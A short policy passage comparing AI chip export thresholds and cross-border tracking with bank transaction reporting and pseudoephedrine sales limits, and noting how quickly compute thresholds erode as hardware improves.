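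Resale abroad removes many of the records that made the older systems work. A US bank report covers a transaction with a US institution, and the pseudoephedrine database covered sales in participating states, but chips can pass through several countries before they reach their user. Financial investigators have an international network for cross-border cases, and there is no equivalent for chip sales. Even in finance, investigators use that network far less than their domestic records. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign counterparts and sent 539, compared with almost 64 million searches of its own data.

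Chip thresholds also need more frequent revision. Inflation took about half a century to cut the value of the $10,000 threshold by a factor of seven, whereas the step from the H100 to the B200 alone more than halved the number of chips allowed under 12 million TPP. Better training methods have the opposite effect and loosen a threshold, because they achieve more with the same computing power. Similarly, the limit of 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month became less of an obstacle when producers found a method that needed less of it.
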